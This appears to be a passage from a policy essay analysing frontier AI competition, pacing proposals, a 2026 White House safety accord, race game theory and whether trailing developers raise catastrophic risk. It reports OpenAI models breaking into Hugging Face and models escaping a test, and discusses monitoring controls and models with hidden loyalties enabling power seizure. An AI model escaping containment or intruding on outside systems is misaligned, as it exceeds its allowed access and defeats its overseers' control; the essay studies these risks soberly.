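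The lawsuit is better evidence, because Musk's filings describe a competitive interest. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned a founding agreement to develop AI for the public's benefit. He withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November he added xAI as a plaintiff and accused OpenAI of pressing investors not to fund its competitors.

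Musk also asked the court for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Investors in OpenAI's latest funding round could ask for their money back if the conversion failed, so an injunction could have made capital much more expensive for OpenAI. The judge refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. OpenAI then countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

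A competitor's lawsuit can still raise a legitimate public question. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the company's mission. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

### Do leaders use rules to shut followers out?

Critics also accuse leading developers of seeking regulation that would hold back their competitors. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that the government should require licenses to develop models above a certain level of capability. The AI researcher Andrew Ng later argued that some large companies were encouraging fear of AI to obtain rules that would burden open-source competitors.

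Such rules can favour a leader because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A $10 million annual audit would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, but over 4% of the $240 million that Cohere earned in 2025.

Leaders can answer this objection by supporting exemptions. According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei repeatedly argues that regulation should exempt smaller companies not working at the frontier. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a California bill, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cohere would fall well below that threshold but Meta would exceed it, so a rule that exempts small companies could still favour the leaders over their richest challengers.

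The leading developers also disagree about regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that opposed AI regulation and began with more than $100 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other donors. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. Anthropic backed Public First, which supported candidates who favour regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were in much the same competitive position but were linked to opposite sides, which would be surprising if regulation reliably protected whoever was ahead.

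### The calls for pacing in September 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. Amodei proposed three steps:

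- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would commit to common rules.
- The United States and China would coordinate the development of AI models.

SpaceX and Google both endorsed pacing while they were behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that pacing isn't only a way to protect a lead. However, their endorsements committed them to very little, since nobody had agreed on a speed. Google, which returned to the top three 18 days later, may also have expected to catch up soon.

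A slowdown is also financially attractive to companies at any rank, because each could spend less on research and earn money from its existing models for longer.

No Chinese developer joined the calls to slow down. Amodei accepted that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. A follower that is four months behind and keeps advancing at the leader's old speed would catch up in four months if the leader paused, eight if the leader went at half speed, and 16 if it went at three-quarters speed.

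David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn regulation to the industry's advantage. But a company that believes in slowing down has good reason to want a rule for everyone. In the main example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one developer nearly stops its capability research alone, the risk falls only to 57%, because its rivals would not slow down. Slowing down alone still reduces the risk in this example, so Sacks's challenge is fair, but declining it does not prove bad faith.

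Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead. For example, Anthropic wants the government to require audits that the company already carries out. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, an objection that would apply whichever company was ahead. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but supervisors have power because the law puts them there. An evaluator who relies on a company's permission, and may hope for a much better-paid job there, is in a weaker position.

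The companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors that agree to limit their own development could be accused of running a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse". *Prizes, Shared Hazard* points out that American guidance already allows regulators to weigh the benefits and harms of joint research and standard-setting. The paper suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

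### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither Amazon nor any European or Chinese developer signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

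1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended break-ins to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

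The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not limit the speed of development or require companies to publish their audit results.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, but even then each company could still choose its own pace.

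*Prizes, Shared Hazard* estimates how much audits could reduce the risk of catastrophe by making companies do more safety work. If each developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the main example would fall to about 54%. If developers also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%. The first estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that racing developers would put all their remaining computing power into research and none into serving customers.

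The accord requires more work from some signatories than others. xAI, which had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety grading in July, had much more to build than Anthropic did. It still signed, perhaps because companies face no penalty for falling short.

### Which limits would help a trailing developer

In an example with invented numbers, a leader has 100 points of capability and a follower has 80. Without rules, each gains 10 points a month. The table shows the capability of each company's best released model after six months under different rules, assuming both companies comply.

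| Rule | Leader | Follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 140 | 2 months |
| Audits delay both companies' releases by a month | 150 | 130 | 2 months |
| Audits delay only the leader's releases by a month | 150 | 140 | 1 month |
| Neither company may gain more than 5 points a month | 130 | 110 | 4 months |
| Neither company may exceed 120 points | 120 | 120 | None |
| Companies must pass a safety test at 120 points; the leader passes at once and the follower needs three months | 160 | 120 | 4 months |

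Auditing every company does not change how far a follower lags, so the effect of audits depends on their cost. A small developer loses more than a rich one, although a good audit may reassure customers who do not know the developer. The European governments had this benefit in mind when they rejected an exemption. Moonshot and DeepSeek would also find it harder than Anthropic to pass a strict audit of safeguards during use, because they cannot monitor the copies of their models that other people run.

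A common speed limit preserves the order of the companies. If each point takes twice as long to gain under the limit, a follower that is 20 points behind stays 20 points behind, but its lag in time doubles. A follower that had been catching up would lose its chance to overtake, while one that had been falling further behind would benefit.

The result changes if the limit applies only at the frontier. A company that needs three months to copy each advance stays 30 points behind a leader gaining 10 points a month, but only 15 points behind one gaining 5. It would therefore benefit from a limit that slows the leader.

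Governments could also limit the computing power used for research, an option discussed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026). If every company had to halve its research computing, one with ten times as much as its rival would keep that advantage. The same cap on each company's total would restrict the company with the most first and help the follower. Leicht reports that Zuckerberg suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that cynics might note that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs, so it would give up less than a leader would.

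A fixed limit on capability helps the follower most, because the follower can keep advancing after the leader has to stop. The pause that Musk supported in 2023 would have worked this way, and so does the leader's voluntary pause in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. But if companies may pass the limit once they prove that their models are safe, the advantage goes to whichever company is better at safety work. The licences that Altman proposed could have had that effect. Judging by the safety grades of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had the best chance of passing such a test first, and most trailing developers would have fallen further behind.

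## The argument that trailing developers raise catastrophic risk

Rules that hold trailing developers back make sense as safety policy only if those developers make a catastrophe more likely. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Trailing developers keep building general models instead of giving up.
2. They take less care than the leaders.
3. Their models can cause a catastrophe, or will be able to within months.
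4. Their closeness makes the leaders hurry.
5. These harms outweigh any risks that trailing developers reduce.

A trailing developer that is careless with a capable model is dangerous whatever the leaders do, and even a careful one can add to the danger if its progress leads a leader to cut its tests short. The argument can therefore hold if trailing developers are careful or if leaders ignore them, but not if both are true. It also needs the last premise, because a company may prevent more harm than it causes.

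### Do trailing developers keep building?

Chinese developers near the frontier have overtaken one another within months. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had taken its place, according to CAISI (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on hacking tests in July.

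Investors have been willing to fund developers that trail the frontier. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A company that can sell shares at about 600 times its yearly revenue doesn't have to recover its research costs soon, so it has little reason to be discouraged by being behind.

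The main objection to the premise that trailing developers stay in the race is that Aleph Alpha, 01.AI, Baichuan and Inflection all left it. However, none of them was close to taking the lead, and many of the researchers who left Inflection and 01.AI went to larger companies. The premise fails mostly for companies that matter little to catastrophic risk, though it could fail for others if share prices fell.

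### Do they take less care?

The safety grades of July 2026 favoured the leaders, and one test of GLM-5.2 gave a starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

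CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks and stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Z.ai had taken some precautions, but they would not stop a competent attacker who hides the motive.

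Users can remove refusal training from an open-weight model, so a careful developer has to act before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This premise is not true of every trailing company. Anthropic published the first safety framework of any major developer while it trailed OpenAI, and in 2026 the leaders' models broke into outside systems. The premise is true of some companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, but being behind may not be the reason.

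### Can their models cause a catastrophe?

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at this level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

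The trailing models that governments had tested by then were well short of this. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 compares two Chinese open-weight models with two American closed ones, with scores in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | Not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
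| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models were far behind in hacking but within ten points in science. The science scores are weak evidence of danger, because the tests use exam questions and making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

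Developers' own figures can make a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, using some non-public tests, estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

Kimi K3 came closer to being dangerous. In July it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way in. The test is therefore weak evidence of how K3 would do against a well-defended target such as a bank.

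A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try many targets. With a 10% chance against each of 22 similar networks, K3 would get into at least one about 90% of the time. Attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

AISI found that open-weight models released in most of 2025 trailed closed models at hacking by six to ten months, and that those released in spring 2026 trailed by four to seven months. If the more recent lag held, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027, counting from OpenAI's announcement. This is a rough guide at best, since AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

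Four to seven months is long enough to write a patch for most software flaws but often too short to install it everywhere. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through that flaw and disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Defences against disease take longer still. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

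A good reply is that large software companies can use Astra to fix flaws for months before criminals can download anything like it. This head start helps hospitals and small firms less, because they are slow to install fixes. It helps even less against a new disease, because a vaccine takes time to test and manufacture however quickly someone designs it.

The premise is therefore plausible for serious hacking within months. For biological weapons, these tests do not settle it.

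### What developers have promised about their rivals

Developers have written down how their rivals' behaviour would affect their own caution. These statements give more direct evidence about whether leaders hurry than any race model does.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

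If OpenAI fell behind and kept this promise, the leader would face less pressure. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In 2026 Anthropic had better safety grades and more revenue than OpenAI, and Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be, but OpenAI kept competing. The promise also does not apply to a careless leader, the kind a rival would be most reluctant to help.

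Later clauses allow a developer to relax its safety requirements if a rival is careless. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. Google DeepMind had been vaguer that February, writing that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

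In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made a stronger promise than it does now, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the policy still allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted frameworks of this kind after Anthropic published the first.

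In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, replaces the pledge with three commitments that depend on rivals. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clauses:

| Developer and date | Situation | Response |
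|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
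| Anthropic, 2026 | All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of Anthropic's commitments covers a careless close competitor, which is the situation a reckless trailing developer would create. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but it does not promise to. Its reason is that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet.

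These clauses are good evidence that a close rival can weaken a leader's caution, because Anthropic has said in advance that losing its lead would release it from a duty to wait. But a rival such as Mistral would trigger the clause only if it was about to build a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines "highly capable" roughly as a model that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress at double the normal rate because of automated research.

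### How a leader behaved under pressure

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence against this argument. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

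OpenAI tightened its precautions even though it could probably have argued for looser rules. It had first treated one of its models as highly capable at hacking in February. In June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 with much weaker safeguards, and AISI found that model about as good on short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treated a rival catching up as a reason to work faster on safety. He said the company felt urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

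The slowdown was modest. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Even the closest open-weight developers were months behind, so a two-week pause gave them little chance to overtake OpenAI. Anthropic was much better placed to benefit. If OpenAI kept the pause short because it feared losing ground, it was probably worried about another leading developer.

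Trailing developers also put pressure on leaders through prices. Axios reported in July that companies were moving routine work to cheap Chinese models, which threatened the high prices that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations depend on. If slightly older capabilities are nearly free, a leader has to keep releasing better models to justify its prices. A trailing developer can create this pressure even if it is several months behind and has no prospect of taking the lead.

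### Does a close rival rule out restraint?

People who say that leaders must race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the danger is large enough.

In its model, two developers can each build superintelligent AI or pause. Winning is worth W, and losing to the rival costs the same amount. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. If both pause, both get zero. A developer that builds while its rival pauses expects

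(1 − q) × W − q × D

which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. With W set at 1, D at 9 and equal chances of finishing first, the expected payoffs are:

| Chance of disaster | Build, rival pauses | Pause, rival pauses | Build, rival builds | Pause, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

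At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, but at 20%, each developer should do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. An agreement to pause can then last without punishments if each side can verify that the other is complying.

The 10% limit is the same for a developer that is behind, because it depends only on what a developer gains by building while its rival pauses. But being behind reduces the benefit of racing against a leader that refuses to pause. At a 20% chance of disaster, a follower with a one-in-ten chance of finishing first has an expected payoff of −2.44 if it builds and −2.60 if it pauses, so a development cost of more than 0.16 would make it pause.

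The model helps answer the claim that restraint is impossible, but it assumes that both sides agree about the danger. If the leader puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the follower puts it at 5%, the follower will keep building during the leader's pause. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to pause. A trailing developer that doubts the danger can therefore make a leader hurry even if stopping would be better for both.

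### Do rivals prevent a dangerous concentration of power?

A leading developer without close rivals could be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what the developer wanted. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle, as Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued in 2025. They worried about company heads or officials with sole access to the strongest models, and about models with a hidden loyalty to one person.

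If another developer has models that are almost as good, other people can use them to uncover such a plot and protect their own systems. In a small example of such protection, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. Mistral made a broader version of this argument to Axios, objecting to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

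A rival provides this protection only to the extent that it is independent. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, and most Western developers buy chips from Nvidia. A Chinese developer is more independent of American companies but not of its own government, so its success could move power from the United States to China instead of spreading it.

Courts, regulators and a company's own staff can also act as checks, even without a second frontier developer. Anthropic's policy requires it to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few people to hide what a model can do. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop any employee, including the chief executive, from misusing them. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

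These effects are hard to weigh because a rival close enough to check a leader's power also makes the leader hurry. Suppose a close rival raises the risk of a catastrophic accident or misuse from 10% to 15% and halves the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. If that second risk started at 8%, the rival does slightly more harm than good, but if it started at 12%, the rival does slightly more good than harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI will tend to accept the fifth premise, while someone who worries mainly about tyranny will tend to reject it.

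### One leader two years ahead, or five level developers

Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the models of a developer two years ahead of everyone else could do tasks about 20 times as long as its nearest rival's models could. If the leader stopped for a year to work on safety, its models could still do tasks more than four times as long. If five developers were level instead, one that stopped for a year would fall behind any that kept going.

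With a two-year lead, the lone leader has time for precautions that a lag of four to seven months does not allow. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than half that long to develop, and hospitals would have a fair chance to repair their computers. But the extra time helps only if the leader holds back its models and spends it on safety.

Several developers have delayed a release when they could. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. Google held back its chatbots before ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic has said it did the same with an early version of Claude in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment.

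In all these cases, the developer delayed a product but not its research. Delaying a release gives outsiders more time to prepare, but it doesn't help contain models inside the company, such as those that escaped from OpenAI's test. It can also hide how far ahead the leader is, which makes an abuse of power easier.

OpenAI's record after GPT-4 is less encouraging. For about a year, no rival had a clearly better model. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had reportedly never received the promised computing power.

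The two-week pause of August 2026 stopped some training, but it followed an accident, and OpenAI had close competition at the time. Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety is the most explicit of its kind but remains untested. A long lead gives a company the opportunity to be careful, but the record supports only moderate confidence that the company would take it.

In a world with five evenly matched developers, none can easily dominate, but each has four rivals to fear. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a pause, it should expect only a 66% chance that all four will. This makes cooperation in a stag hunt, where each developer benefits from pausing only if all the others do too, much harder than it would be with one rival.

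None of the five developers is behind, yet the pressure to hurry is greater than in the world with many trailing developers and one distant leader. The pressure comes from close competition, and a company can compete closely without trailing. Without any trailing developers in December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have been racing each other.

The lone leader is the safer choice if someone outside the company can make it use its lead well, but the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gives nobody that power. Without such supervision, the choice depends on how much one trusts the company and on whether its leadership might change within two years.

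### Which developers the argument fits

The first four premises hold for some trailing developers and not for others:

| Developers | Keep building | Less careful than the leaders | Dangerous within months | Make leaders hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, Baichuan | No | Unclear | Unlikely | No |
| Mistral, Cohere | Yes | Mistral yes, Cohere unclear | Unlikely, except perhaps in hacking | Hardly |
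| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Yes | Mostly | Probably, in hacking | Partly, through prices and fear of China |
| Meta, SpaceX | Yes | Yes, especially SpaceX | Probably | Yes, when close |
| Google in September 2026 | Yes | Slightly | Probably | Yes |

The argument is strongest for the Chinese open-weight developers, and mainly for the risk of misuse. Their models are close enough to the frontier to help criminals, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. This part of the argument does not depend on how the leading developers react. Moonshot's removal of hacking material weakens the argument only slightly for that company, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

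Meta and SpaceX keep their best models closed, so they can still correct or withdraw them. The concern about them is partly their weaker safety work and partly the pressure they put on the leaders as they catch up. Both companies are also rich enough to challenge a dominant leader, so the fifth premise is hardest to judge in their case.

Mistral and Cohere are too far behind to put much pressure on the leaders or act as much of a check on them. Holding them back would do little for safety, unless one of them came to specialise in something dangerous, such as hacking.

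Google fits the argument worst. It had nearly the same safety grade as OpenAI in July 2026, and it soon regained the lead. A rule that classed trailing developers as dangerous would have applied to Google in early September and stopped applying within eight weeks, although its staff and safety procedures stayed much the same.
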